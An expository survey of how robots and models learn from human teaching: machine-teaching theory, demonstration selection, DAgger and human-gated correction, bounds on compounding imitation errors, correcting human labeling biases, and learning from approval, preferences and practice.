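*Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014) uses a dividing line on a scale to illustrate how choosing examples well can reduce the number needed. Suppose the coffee robot now has a sourness sensor and must learn when milk is too sour to serve. It has 1,000 milk samples, ordered from freshest to sourest. The robot always draws its line between the sourest sample labeled good so far and the freshest one labeled bad.

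A teacher who knows where the line belongs needs only two examples, the last good sample and the first bad one. A robot that can ask about samples of its own choice starts in the middle and halves the remaining range with each answer, so it needs about ten questions ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$). A robot that receives samples at random can't locate the line exactly until it has received the two the teacher would have picked, which takes 667 samples on average.

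According to Cakmak and Thomaz, the most popular measure of how hard something is to teach is the teaching dimension, which they take from a 1995 paper by Goldman and Kearns. Let $C$ be the set of concepts that the learner considers possible, and let $T_c$ be the set of lessons that rule out every concept except $c$. If $|\tau|$ is the number of examples in a lesson $\tau$, then

$$TD(C) = \max_{c \in C}\; \min_{\tau \in T_c} |\tau|$$

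The teaching dimension of a set of concepts is the smallest number of examples needed to teach the hardest concept in the set. When each concept is a cutoff on a scale, the teaching dimension is two, however many samples there are.

Concepts with more parts take more examples to teach. In one of Cakmak and Thomaz's tasks, a robot has to learn what makes a cartoon face angry. The faces have 16 features with two possible values each, which gives 65,536 faces. A face is angry if the outer ends of its eyebrows point up and its mouth turns down. Four examples are enough to teach this. The teacher shows an angry face, then a second angry face with the opposite value for all 14 of the other features, which proves that none of the 14 matters. The teacher then shows two faces that aren't angry, one that differs from an angry face only in its eyebrows and one that differs only in its mouth, which proves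 that both features matter. The lesson works because the learner considers only rules that list required features. A learner that also considered rules with an "or" could explain the same four faces in other ways.

Each example rules out some wrong concepts, and the teacher wants the smallest set of examples that rules out all of them. This is the set-cover problem, and no known method solves every large case quickly. A common shortcut, the greedy method, picks at each step the example that rules out the most remaining wrong concepts.

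A robot learning a movement has to estimate numbers from noisy data and may never get them exactly right. Aoyama and Howard (2021), in *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills*, use a form of machine teaching that allows for this. Write $\theta^*$ for the target numbers, $\mathcal{A}(D)$ for the numbers that the learner computes from the data $D$, $\rho$ for the error between the two, and $\varepsilon(D)$ for the effort of providing the data, which may not exceed a budget $n_B$. The teacher then looks for

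$$D^{*} = \arg\min_{D}\; \rho\big(\mathcal{A}(D),\, \theta^{*}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varepsilon(D) \le n_B$$

An obvious objection to this formula is that an engineer who has $\theta^*$ could copy it into the robot. Aoyama and Howard reply that the target usually exists only implicitly, in the skill of somebody who can do the task. But then no program can solve the formula, because $\theta^*$ is one of its inputs. For robots, then, machine teaching is more useful for finding out what good examples look like than for producing them.

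### Choosing where a demonstration starts

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, extended the idea from single examples to whole demonstrations. Their learner uses inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the type of ground in each square of a map, and it has to find the weights $w$. When the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$, the learner concludes that $a$ was at least as good as any alternative $b$:

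$$w^{\top}\big(\mu_{s,a} - \mu_{s,b}\big) \ge 0$$

Here $\mu_{s,a}$ records how much of each feature the expert will meet after taking action $a$. Every such inequality eliminates some of the possible weights, and the teacher tries to eliminate as many as it can with each demonstration:

1. It draws a large number of candidate weights at random from the allowed range.
2. For every possible starting point, it works out the expert's route and counts the candidates that would still fit if the learner saw that route.
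3. It picks the starting point that leaves the fewest. If the expert has several equally good routes from there, it samples some of them and shows the one that eliminates the most candidates.
4. It repeats the process until further demonstrations stop helping.

Suppose a dark square carries ten times the penalty of a light one, and the expert can either cross three dark squares or walk around them on light ones. If the way around is 6 squares long, the expert takes it, and the learner discovers only that the dark penalty is more than twice the light one. If the way around is 29 squares long, the expert still takes it, because three dark squares are as bad as 30 light ones. The learner then knows that the dark penalty is more than about 9.7 times the light one. The best starting points in Cakmak and Lopes's maps are those where two routes are almost equally good, so the expert's choice between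 them is informative.

The participants in *Showing versus Doing* took detours, but Cakmak and Lopes's teacher always takes the best route and chooses only where it starts. A robot can therefore draw the right conclusions from this teacher's demonstrations by treating them as ordinary expert behaviour, without needing to know whether somebody is teaching.

Cakmak and Lopes compared their method with demonstrations by the same expert from random starting points. In two tasks about the penalties for crossing different types of ground, the learner needed on average 16 times as many random demonstrations to do as well. In two tasks with a choice of destinations, it needed 8 times as many. These were small maps with three features, and the teacher knew the exact weights. The greedy method is guaranteed to eliminate at least 63% as many candidates as the best possible set of the same size, but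 this guarantee is weak when the best set would eliminate nearly all of them.

### People as teachers of machines

Cakmak and Lopes then turned the algorithm's strategy into advice and tried it on 80 people online, ten in each of eight groups. Participants clicked on a square of the map, a computer drew the best route from it, and they decided whether to use that route as a demonstration. Nobody could make a mistake in the task itself, so the experiment tested only their teaching. Half the participants were told only to choose informative routes. The others also read that a route is more informative if the alternatives near its start are good too.

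Five of 40 people found an optimal set of demonstrations without the advice, and 17 of 40 did with it. On the map with heavily penalized dark ground, the advice reduced the average share of candidate weights still possible from 54% to 30%, but the algorithm's own demonstration left only 0.06%. According to the printed test results, the improvement from advice on this map was the only one of the four that was statistically significant, though the paper's text names a different task. Some people chose poorly because they assumed the longest path was the most informative.

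Cakmak and Thomaz found a similar pattern in four experiments with concepts like the angry face. In the largest, with 160 people, half received step-by-step instructions based on the optimal lesson. Of the 80 without instructions, 17 gave enough examples to identify the rule, and only one did so with the fewest possible. Of the 80 with instructions, 41 gave enough examples, 17 of them with the fewest possible. After the number of examples in an optimal lesson, the instructed group's robots classified 82% of faces correctly, compared with 39% for the other group.

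Many people had trouble following the instructions because they lost track of which features they had already changed. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest having the person show the first two angry faces and the robot then ask about one feature at a time, which produces the same optimal lesson.

The other three experiments, with 40 people each, tested a looser rule of thumb, which was to vary the examples and favour borderline cases. For faces, the rule worked better than no guidance but worse than the exact steps. When people taught a program to tell photographs of polar bears from those of other animals, the rule made the program more accurate after five examples. The advantage was gone by the end, because there were only 50 photographs and both groups had shown the program enough of them. When people taught a program to recognise the letter alpha drawn with a mouse, the group with the rule was still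 significantly ahead at the end.

Cakmak and Thomaz note that the examples people chose were poor for these particular learners but might be ideal for others. They describe an earlier experiment by Khan, Zhu and Mutlu in which people taught where a dividing line falls on a scale. Most participants started at the two extremes, and nobody went straight to the two examples next to the line. Starting with clear cases and moving to harder ones makes sense for some learners, and people have had more practice teaching humans than programs that remember everything.

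### Training people to teach robots

Nobody can calculate the best lesson for most physical tasks, so *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) judges teachers by their results. It defines teaching efficiency as the share of test situations the robot can handle after training, divided by the number of demonstrations.

In Sena and Howard's first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics moved a small robot arm through a maze by hand. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from any of 140 points in a starting zone. Each person taught it under three conditions. In one they received no feedback, and in another a display showed after each demonstration which starting points the robot could now manage. The third combined the display with rules about where to start the next demonstration. Median efficiency was 7.6% without feedback,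 13.4% with the display and 14% with the display and rules. Sena and Howard call this an improvement of about 180%, but 13.4 is roughly 180% of 7.6, so the gain is closer to 80%. They don't mention varying the order of the conditions, so some of the gain could come from practice.

The second experiment is closer to the original question about experts and teachers, because its 36 participants worked at a plant nursery and were experts at sorting plants but had no background in robotics. They taught a larger arm to pick any of 100 plants from a tray and drop it in a bin. One group received no feedback, one watched the robot repeat their latest demonstration, and one chose which plants the robot should attempt. After every demonstration, a fourth group watched it attempt the same five plants, four in the corners and one in the centre. This group averaged 23.5% efficiency, against 13% to 15%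 for the others. The paper's figure of 169% is again a ratio, and the gain is about 70%. People who chose their own tests did little better than people with no feedback, apparently because they didn't know what to test.

Efficiency can be a misleading measure, though, because it is calculated per demonstration, which can favour a teacher who stops early. Across all their lessons, the most efficient group's robots failed on 827 plants that nobody had demonstrated, compared with 485 to 619 in the other groups. Sena and Howard suggest that these participants either stopped too soon or ran out of time. Each test took about 25 seconds and five tests followed every demonstration, so a 15-minute lesson had room for seven demonstrations at most. This group's individual demonstrations were the most useful, but a nursery that needed the whole tray sorted might have preferred one of the other groups.

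Aoyama and Howard used machine teaching to give people a score before the robot learned anything. Their robot was a pendulum with a motor, and it had to estimate two numbers from two examples. Each example gave a position, a speed and the right motor force. If the examples are nearly alike, a small error in the force can throw off the estimates badly, just as it is hard to judge the slope of a line from two points close together. Aoyama and Howard describe each example by a vector of length one, and if $\omega$ is the angle between the two vectors, the score is

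$$s = 100\,\lvert \sin \omega \rvert$$

Examples at right angles score 100, and examples 10 degrees apart score 17.

In an online experiment with 32 people, one group saw this score while choosing examples in one of the rounds. Their examples improved by 39 points on average, while the control group's got 4 points worse. The robot's error also fell more than the control group's, but that difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.062$), so the abstract's reduction of "up to 66.5%" is a best case. After the score was removed, the trained group's examples for the skill they had practised were no better than at the start, but their examples for a second skill were 35 points better than before. It is hard to see why the training would carry over to a new skill without lasting on the old one, and in a study this small the pattern may be due to chance.

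Later experiments report clearer effects on what the robot learned. Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024), in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, measured teaching by the accuracy of the robot's movements. After training, people taught 79% better on average, and 64% better for skills the training had not included. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, used a robot that combines demonstrations with reinforcement learning. Guidance with only eight demonstrations improved the robot's learning by 89% on the skill people had practised and by 70% on others. Howard is an author of all four robot studies, so they do not confirm one another independently.

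### When the teacher is wrong about the learner

All these methods rely on knowing accurately how the learner learns. In the polar bear experiment, several people chose a photograph of a panda as a borderline case. Pandas look like polar bears to a person, but the program compared only the colours in different parts of each picture, and by that measure the panda was not borderline. The mistake did little harm because it wasted only one example.

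An optimal lesson can go much more badly wrong, because it is designed around the learner's quirks. Suppose that the coffee robot has to learn how many spoons of coffee to use per cup, and the right answer is 2. It uses ridge regression, a standard method that pulls its estimates towards zero. After one example with $x$ cups and $y$ spoons, its estimate is

$$\hat{w} = \frac{xy}{x^{2} + \lambda}$$

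where $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull. If $\lambda$ is 1, an honest example of two cups and four spoons leads to an estimate of 1.6. A teacher who knows $\lambda$ can cancel the pull by showing five spoons for two cups, and the robot then learns exactly 2. But a teacher who wrongly believes that $\lambda$ is 50 will show 54 spoons for two cups, and the robot will learn to put 21.6 spoons in every cup. A plain demonstration would have been far safer.

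Wang, Wu and Goodman simulated teachers in this position in *Know Thy Student* (2022). When the teacher guessed $\lambda$, the learner's errors could become arbitrarily large as the range of possible values grew. Another teacher tested the learner first. It picked a plausible value of $\lambda$, gave a trial lesson based on it, and compared the learner's answer to a question with the answer a learner with that $\lambda$ would give. It then used the size of the mismatch to choose the next value to try. After five such tests, the teacher could bring the learner's error close to zero.

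Other learners are less sensitive. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with support vector machines, which learn to separate two classes of examples. When the classes were easy to separate, guessing, testing and ordinary training data worked equally well.

In a third setting, the learner already knew some of the routes to a goal on a grid. The teacher asked which way the learner would move from a few squares and used the answers to choose where to start its demonstrations. This worked better than starting from random squares, and fewer of the demonstrations repeated what the learner already knew. Wang and colleagues also report that learners needed up to 16,000 times fewer training steps than the teacher had. That figure compares a taught learner with one that learned by trial and error, and it doesn't include the training the teacher needed.

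If the teacher can't test the learner, it may still be able to watch it. The simulated learners of Grislain and colleagues want to open one of four coloured doors, and each needs the key of the same colour. Some see only a patch of 3 by 3 squares in front of them, some see 5 by 5, and some see everything. The teacher knows neither the learner's goal $g$ nor its field of view $v$, so it watches the learner in a small room and updates its beliefs after each move $a_k$:

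$$b_{k+1}(g,v) \;\propto\; b_k(g,v)\;\hat{\pi}(a_k \mid g, v)$$

The teacher gives probability $b_k(g,v)$ to each combination of goal $g$ and view $v$, and $\hat{\pi}$ is its model of how a learner with that goal and view would move. For example, if the learner passes a green key two squares to its side, it either doesn't want the green door or has the narrowest view. The teacher then picks a demonstration for a larger grid of nine rooms.

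Grislain and colleagues compared a teacher that had an exact model of the learner's behaviour with one that assumed only that the learner heads for its goal efficiently. After a full episode, even the teacher with the rougher model did better than one that ignored the learner. For learners with a limited view, the teacher with the exact model did about as well as one that knew everything from the start.

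When the teacher with the rough model had seen only ten of the learner's moves, the value of its demonstrations (the learner's reward minus the cost of teaching) fell by about 100% for learners with the narrowest view, 75% for those with the 5-by-5 view and 25% for those that saw everything. A teacher that ignored the learner and gave the demonstration best suited to the average one did significantly better for all three kinds of learner. For learners that saw everything, even a teacher that guessed their goal and view at random did better. The rough model probably failed because a learner that can't see its key has to explore, and a teacher that expects it to head straight for its goal will misread the exploring. The teacher with the exact model did better than every teacher that ignored the learner, even though it also saw only those ten moves.

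## Errors in situations the expert never reaches

A recording covers only the situations the demonstrator got into, and skilled demonstrators rarely get into trouble. The self-driving van ALVINN is an early example. *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) describes a version that learned from camera images paired with a human driver's steering. A competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recording has many images from there and hardly any from the verge. If the van drifts towards the verge, its network has to steer from images unlike those it trained on.

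ALVINN drove well all the same, averaging 1.6 cm from the centre of the road, compared with 4.0 cm for a human driver. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) says the 1989 system learned from simulated road images. (The two accounts probably describe different versions, since they also give different sizes for the network.) A simulator can draw the road from any position, including those a careful driver avoids.

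### How one error leads to others

Suppose that a robot copies an expert on a task of $T$ steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. In the states that the expert reaches, the robot chooses a different action from the expert's with probability $\varepsilon_t$ at step $t$, and with probability $\varepsilon$ on average over all steps. Until its first error, the robot's run is the same as an expert's. After an error it may be in a state that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 on every step that remains. If $\Delta$ is the robot's expected extra cost compared with the expert's, then

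$$\Delta \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; \varepsilon T^2$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 100, which is already the maximum possible cost of a run, so it guarantees nothing. The true worst case is lower but still bad. If the robot errs independently on 1% of steps and one error ruins the rest of the run, the expected cost is about 37. If the expert could repair each error immediately, the expected cost would be $\varepsilon T = 1$.

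Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the $\varepsilon T^2$ bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell is tight, meaning that on some tasks the cost does grow with the square of $T$. In an example by Kääriäinen, a program predicts a sequence, using each prediction as the input for the next. If it errs 1% of the time when its input is correct, his formula gives about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100.

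The growth depends on how much harm one error does. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues compare a run in which the robot acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes with one in which the robot acts for one step more. The extra step matters only if the robot errs on it, and then it adds at most $u$. Adding up all the steps gives

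$$\Delta \le u\,\varepsilon\, T$$

But $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the states that the robot itself reaches. Ordinary demonstrations don't reveal this rate, and training on them doesn't directly reduce it.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm to reduce it. They called it DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, and in its simplest form it works like this:

1. The robot trains on the expert's demonstrations by behaviour cloning.
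2. The robot performs the task, and the computer records the states that it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action that the expert would have taken there. The robot's own actions are not used as examples.
4. The computer adds the labelled states to all the earlier data.
5. The robot retrains on the whole collection and goes back to step 2.
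6. After the last round, the engineers keep whichever of the successive policies did best in a test.

If a coffee robot knocks over a cup in step 2, it gets a label for that situation in step 3, even though no barista knocked one over while demonstrating. The expert may also take some of the robot's turns in step 2, as long as the expert's share of turns, averaged over the rounds, shrinks towards zero.

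After roughly $uT$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most $u\,\varepsilon_N T$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on the states from all $N$ rounds. The expert must be able to name the right action in any state, and the robot must be able to represent a policy that fits all the labels, or $\varepsilon_N$ will be large. Errors must also be repairable. If one error can ruin the whole run, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. The proof assumes a strongly convex training loss (one with a single, well-defined minimum), which deep networks don't have. It also assumes unlimited attempts in each round. With only a few, the number of rounds in the guarantee grows with $u^2T^2$. Osa and colleagues add that any "no-regret" method can replace retraining on all the data. The average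 loss of such a method approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight.

In practice, DAgger needed far fewer rounds than the theory suggests. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track, and a human expert supplied the steering. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of one lap each and never fell after 15.

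In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, which the learner couldn't see. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned player had no example of what to do when right against one and often got stuck there. DAgger's player also got stuck at first, but the expert labelled those positions with the correct actions, and the player learned to get out. On stages about 4,250 units long, it travelled 2,980 units on average, and 3,030 when the expert took a shrinking share of the turns during training. The small gain may have come from more varied data, since the early rounds otherwise contained many examples of Mario stuck in one place.

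The benefit was much smaller in a handwriting task, where a program reads a word letter by letter and uses its last guess to help with the next. Accuracy was 83.6% when the program trained with the correct previous letter and 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong guess has little effect on later ones because the image of the next letter doesn't depend on it.

### Letting a person take over

With DAgger, people have to say how they would steer while the robot controls the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that this can be unsafe, and that people's labels are likely to get worse because the controls seem to lag. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) adds that people act partly on memory, so they may label the same state differently the second time.

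In HG-DAgger (HG is short for "human-gated"), a person watches the robot, takes control when it gets into trouble and hands control back afterwards. The recording then contains a real recovery by someone who could feel the robot respond. HG-DAgger also learns a threshold for how uncertain the robot's network can be before a situation counts as risky. It did better than both DAgger and behaviour cloning in simulated and real driving. Expert Intervention Learning, a later method by Spencer and others, also learns from the moments when the person could have stepped in and didn't.

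Takeovers fit the original theory less well. While the person is driving, the car is back in states that an expert reaches, and DAgger's guarantee requires the expert's share of control to shrink towards zero. That share will shrink if the car needs less help as it improves. But if an anxious supervisor keeps taking the wheel early, that share may not shrink, and the mistakes the car would have gone on to make will never appear in the data.

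### When plain copying is enough

The most serious challenge to this line of work is that the $\varepsilon T^2$ bound treats the error rate as fixed. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed how well a learner does after training on $n$ complete demonstrations and found that copying can be much safer than the bound suggests.

A simplified version of their argument counts runs, not steps. Suppose that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and that the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the expert's. For each candidate, let $\rho$ be the probability that it disagrees with the expert at least once in a whole demonstration. If $R$ is the most that a run can cost, then $\Delta \le R\rho$, because a run without any disagreement costs nothing extra. A candidate agrees with all $n$ demonstrations with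 probability $(1-\rho)^n$, which is at most $e^{-n\rho}$. With probability $1-\delta$, every candidate that fits all the data therefore satisfies

$$\rho \le \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \le R\,\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Foster and colleagues prove a bound of this form, with a larger constant, for the standard behaviour-cloning objective. The number of steps, $T$, affects the bound only through $R$. If each step can add a penalty of up to 1, then $R = T$ and the bound grows in proportion to $T$, but if the total penalty for a run is at most 1, the bound doesn't grow with $T$.

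The robot that errs independently on 1% of steps now seems less of a concern, because training will find a better candidate if one exists. The robot would disagree with the expert at least once in 63% of 100-step demonstrations, so its chance of fitting ten of them perfectly is about 1 in 23,000. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, $\rho$ is below 1% with 95% confidence, and the expected extra cost over 100 steps is below 1, which matches the $\varepsilon T$ in the earlier example, without any correction.

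Foster and colleagues also construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which no method can do better than a constant times $T/n$. This holds even if the expert labels the states the learner reaches and a single wrong action can lower the total reward by at most 1. DAgger therefore has no advantage that applies to every set of policies.

The result depends on three conditions, and faster growth can return if any of them fails. First, the learner must use one rule throughout the task. If it learns a separate rule for each step, the logarithm of the number of candidates grows with $T$ and the bound is quadratic again, though DAgger can then do better. Second, the expert must act predictably. If the expert acts at random, learning can require a number of demonstrations that grows with $T^2$, and in the worst case correction doesn't help. Third, the learner must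 be able to represent the expert's policy. The learner in the racing game was a linear formula applied to a tiny image, so it probably couldn't represent the human expert's policy, and some disagreement would have remained after any number of laps.

Correction can also save the learner from copying something difficult. In another constructed example, the expert's first move follows a complicated random pattern, but the right second move can make up for any first move. A learner that copies the expert has to learn the pattern, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the second move from a handful of attempts. Similarly, a barista might choose cups by a complicated private system, but a robot could use any cup if it then adjusted the amount of coffee.

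In experiments, Foster and colleagues varied the length of a simulated walking task and of the Atari game BeamRider, and the copier's loss did not grow significantly with length. It did grow in a task of closing open brackets in the right order, where longer strings required a more complex expert. The learners had the same network design as the expert, which guaranteed that they could represent its policy, but few robots that learn from a person have that guarantee.

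### When the robot can never match exactly

The argument about whole runs requires exact agreement. A robot can press the same button as the expert, but if the expert turns a joint by 31.4 degrees, the robot might turn it by 31.3. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can estimate a smooth rule ever more closely with more data and still have no chance of matching it exactly. Then $\rho$ is 1, and the bound $R\rho$ is the largest possible loss in a run.

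Small differences between the copier and the expert can lead to large losses even in stable systems, where the effect of a nudge dies away exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues studied systems that are stable both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. They constructed tasks of $T$ steps on which a simple copier's loss is on the order of $1.05^T$ times the error it could achieve on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that factor is about 130.

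An invented example with a cart shows how copying can make a stable system unstable. When nobody steers, any drift from the line halves at every step. The steering may be wired normally or in reverse. An expert who knows the wiring always steers against the drift, turning 1 cm to the right into 0.5 cm to the left. If the expert never leaves the line, the recordings look the same with either wiring. A robot that assumes the wrong wiring turns a drift of 1 cm into 1.5 cm, then 2.25 cm, and is 58 cm off after ten steps. Not steering would have been safer, but in the tasks that Simchowitz and colleagues construct, doing nothing doesn't match the demonstrations.

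The proof covers any method that learns only from recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning without further practice, provided that the resulting policy is smooth, responds only to the current state, and has either no randomness or the same amount everywhere. Two techniques already popular in robotics fall outside these limits. In action chunking, the robot commits to several movements before it looks again. A diffusion policy generates movements from random noise, and the amount of randomness can vary between states. In a simulation of one of the hard tasks, diffusion policies drifted less than ordinary cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced the drift further. In the long run, though, every trained policy did worse than both random steering and no steering. If the system is unstable, no policy learned from recordings alone can keep errors from growing exponentially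 in the worst case.

The two papers are compatible because Foster and colleagues assume that the learner can match the expert's actions exactly, while Simchowitz and colleagues study tasks where it can't. Continuous actions don't always cause trouble, since the walking task has them and its losses stayed level. The exponential result shows that copying can go badly wrong in some well-behaved systems, but it doesn't show how common such systems are among real robots.

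Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behaviour cloning works well when the expert's data cover the possible states widely enough and the expert reliably brings the system back. An expert who demonstrates the task without ever leaving the line provides the narrowest data, but one who is teaching could leave it on purpose to show the way back.

### How people's corrections go wrong

DAgger's theory assumes a reliable source of corrections, but people make characteristic errors when they correct a robot. In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues measured these errors with a driving simulator. Participants watched recorded drives and turned a steering wheel to show what the car should have done, although the car didn't respond. A planning algorithm computed the ideal steering for comparison. Some people habitually turned the wheel too far and others not far enough, and some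 reacted late while others steered early.

MIND MELD learns to undo these habits. If $a_t$ is a person's label at time $t$ and $o_t$ is the ideal one, a network learns to predict the difference

$$d_t = o_t - a_t$$

from the person's labels just before and after $t$, together with a short list of numbers that describes that person's style. Data from 76 people trained the network. Each of 42 new participants then corrected the same recorded drives, which let the program work out their style, and went on to train a car on a different course. The program added the predicted difference to each new label before the car learned from it.

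The adjustment brought the new participants' labels 37.6% closer to the ideal on the recorded drives. Cars trained with it reached the goal 2.1 times as often as cars trained with DAgger and 2.6 times as often as cars trained by behaviour cloning. DAgger's cars therefore reached the goal only about 1.2 times as often as the cloned ones, a much smaller advantage than in the racing game. This may slightly understate DAgger's advantage, because participants in the cloning condition watched the car's latest attempt before each new demonstration and could aim the next one at its mistakes. MIND MELD's lead over DAgger tended to be larger for people who reacted later (a correlation of 0.36), which suggests that late labels were part of the reason DAgger did worse.

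People who knew how to drive didn't always give good corrections. But Schrum and colleagues didn't report whether the best drivers were also the best correctors, so the two skills may still be related. MIND MELD also needs practice tasks with known ideal answers, which are easy to compute for a simulated car but much harder for folding a shirt.

### Corrections and practice on working robots

Robots that fold shirts now learn from a combination of demonstrations, corrections and practice. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe one such system, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, in *π\*0.6*. The model, $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. It trains first on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations across many tasks and robots, then on demonstrations of the specific task it will perform. Then it practises that task. A person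 marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to fix a mistake.

The training method, RECAP, has to identify which movements in this data were good. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is done, with a large penalty for failure. If it predicts 100 more steps, and ten steps later predicts only 80, the robot has saved ten steps. RECAP labels movements that do well enough on this measure as positive and the rest as negative. The model trains on both kinds with their labels, and engineers then run it with the label set to positive. RECAP always labels corrections as positive, on the assumption that the operator knows best.

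On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, the robot completed more than twice as many successful runs per hour as it had after demonstrations alone, and failed about half as often. Success rates passed 90% on every task except the varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

Practice accounts for a good part of the improvement. When the robots learned to fold T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections raised the number of items folded per hour by 50%. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold one shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which it had often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. For assembling boxes, each round combined 600 unassisted attempts with 360 in which an operator stepped in. Output fell after the first round but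 reached twice its original level after the second. Amin and colleagues did not test corrections without practice, so the operators' contribution to that gain is unknown.

Amin and colleagues say that operators' corrections can prevent disasters and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself, but that taking over disrupts the task, the quality of the help varies, and corrections don't teach finer points such as speed. Practice still needs people to judge each attempt and reset the scene. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to humanoid robots in shops and keeps all three sources of data. It also retrains from the original model in every round, as Amin and colleagues do, because they found that this helps keep the robot's behaviour from drifting over successive rounds.

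## Feedback on the learner's own attempts

The people who marked the shirt-folding robot's attempts as successes or failures had to recognise a well-folded shirt, but they didn't have to show the robot how to fold one. Many skills are easier to judge than to perform. Judges also respond to what the learner actually does, including mistakes that no expert would make. But a score carries much less information than a demonstration, because a robot that gets a low score for spilling coffee still has to find out what it should have done.

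### Approval and preferences

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) describe TAMER, a method in which a person trains a learner only by watching it and signaling approval or disapproval. TAMER trains a model to predict these signals, and the learner takes the action with the highest predicted approval. The learner doesn't add up later rewards, because Knox and Stone assume the person considers an action's consequences before judging it.

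People don't hand out approval at a fixed rate, though. An owner may praise a puppy the first time it sits and take no notice the hundredth time. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people's ratings of a behaviour depended on how the learner had been behaving before. Their algorithm, COACH, therefore treats each signal as a comparison with the learner's current habits:

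$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the reward expected after the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the reward expected if it follows its current policy. COACH treats fading praise as a sign that the action has become normal, while TAMER could treat it as a sign that the action has become worse.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked for comparisons instead of ratings in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched two short clips of a learner's behaviour and picked the better one. A reward model then learned to give the clips scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ that made the choices probable:

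$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons of its attempts, which took less than an hour to make. Few people could have demonstrated the backflip by controlling the robot's joints. Chatbot developers later applied the same method to pairs of written answers to train the reward model in their three-step recipe.

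### Copying answers or practising

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In one task, a model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

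A model whose score drops to 1.3% can probably still find its way but keeps answering in the old vocabulary. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tracing much of the failure to training examples that all had the same instructions. When they varied the instructions during training, supervised models handled new ones, and examples with worked-out reasoning helped with harder problems. Demonstrations in which a king always counts as 10 are ambiguous in the same way as those of the barista whose nearest cup is always clean.

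In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue more broadly that a system trained on human data can become competent at most things people do but can't go beyond what people already know. They conclude that new theorems and technologies will have to come from systems that learn from the results of their own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and produced a hundred million more by practising with a proof checker.

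A machine that learns by copying people can sometimes outperform them. ALVINN, for instance, kept closer to the centre of the road than a human driver did. Such a machine can average out its demonstrators' occasional mistakes, but averaging won't produce an idea that none of them had.

AlphaProof also illustrates the usual reply to Silver and Sutton, that practice tends to start from a copied policy. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) reports how much each training stage contributed for a model that manipulates objects in a simulator. The original model solved none of 100 test situations, because every attempt ended in invalidly formatted output. It solved 14 after supervised training on 1,475 examples from another model, and 84 after 64 rounds of reinforcement learning. Practice accounts for 70 of those 84, but it needs some successes to learn from, because if every attempt scores zero, there is no basis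 for favoring one over another. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning failed when they skipped the supervised stage, because the model didn't follow the instructions.

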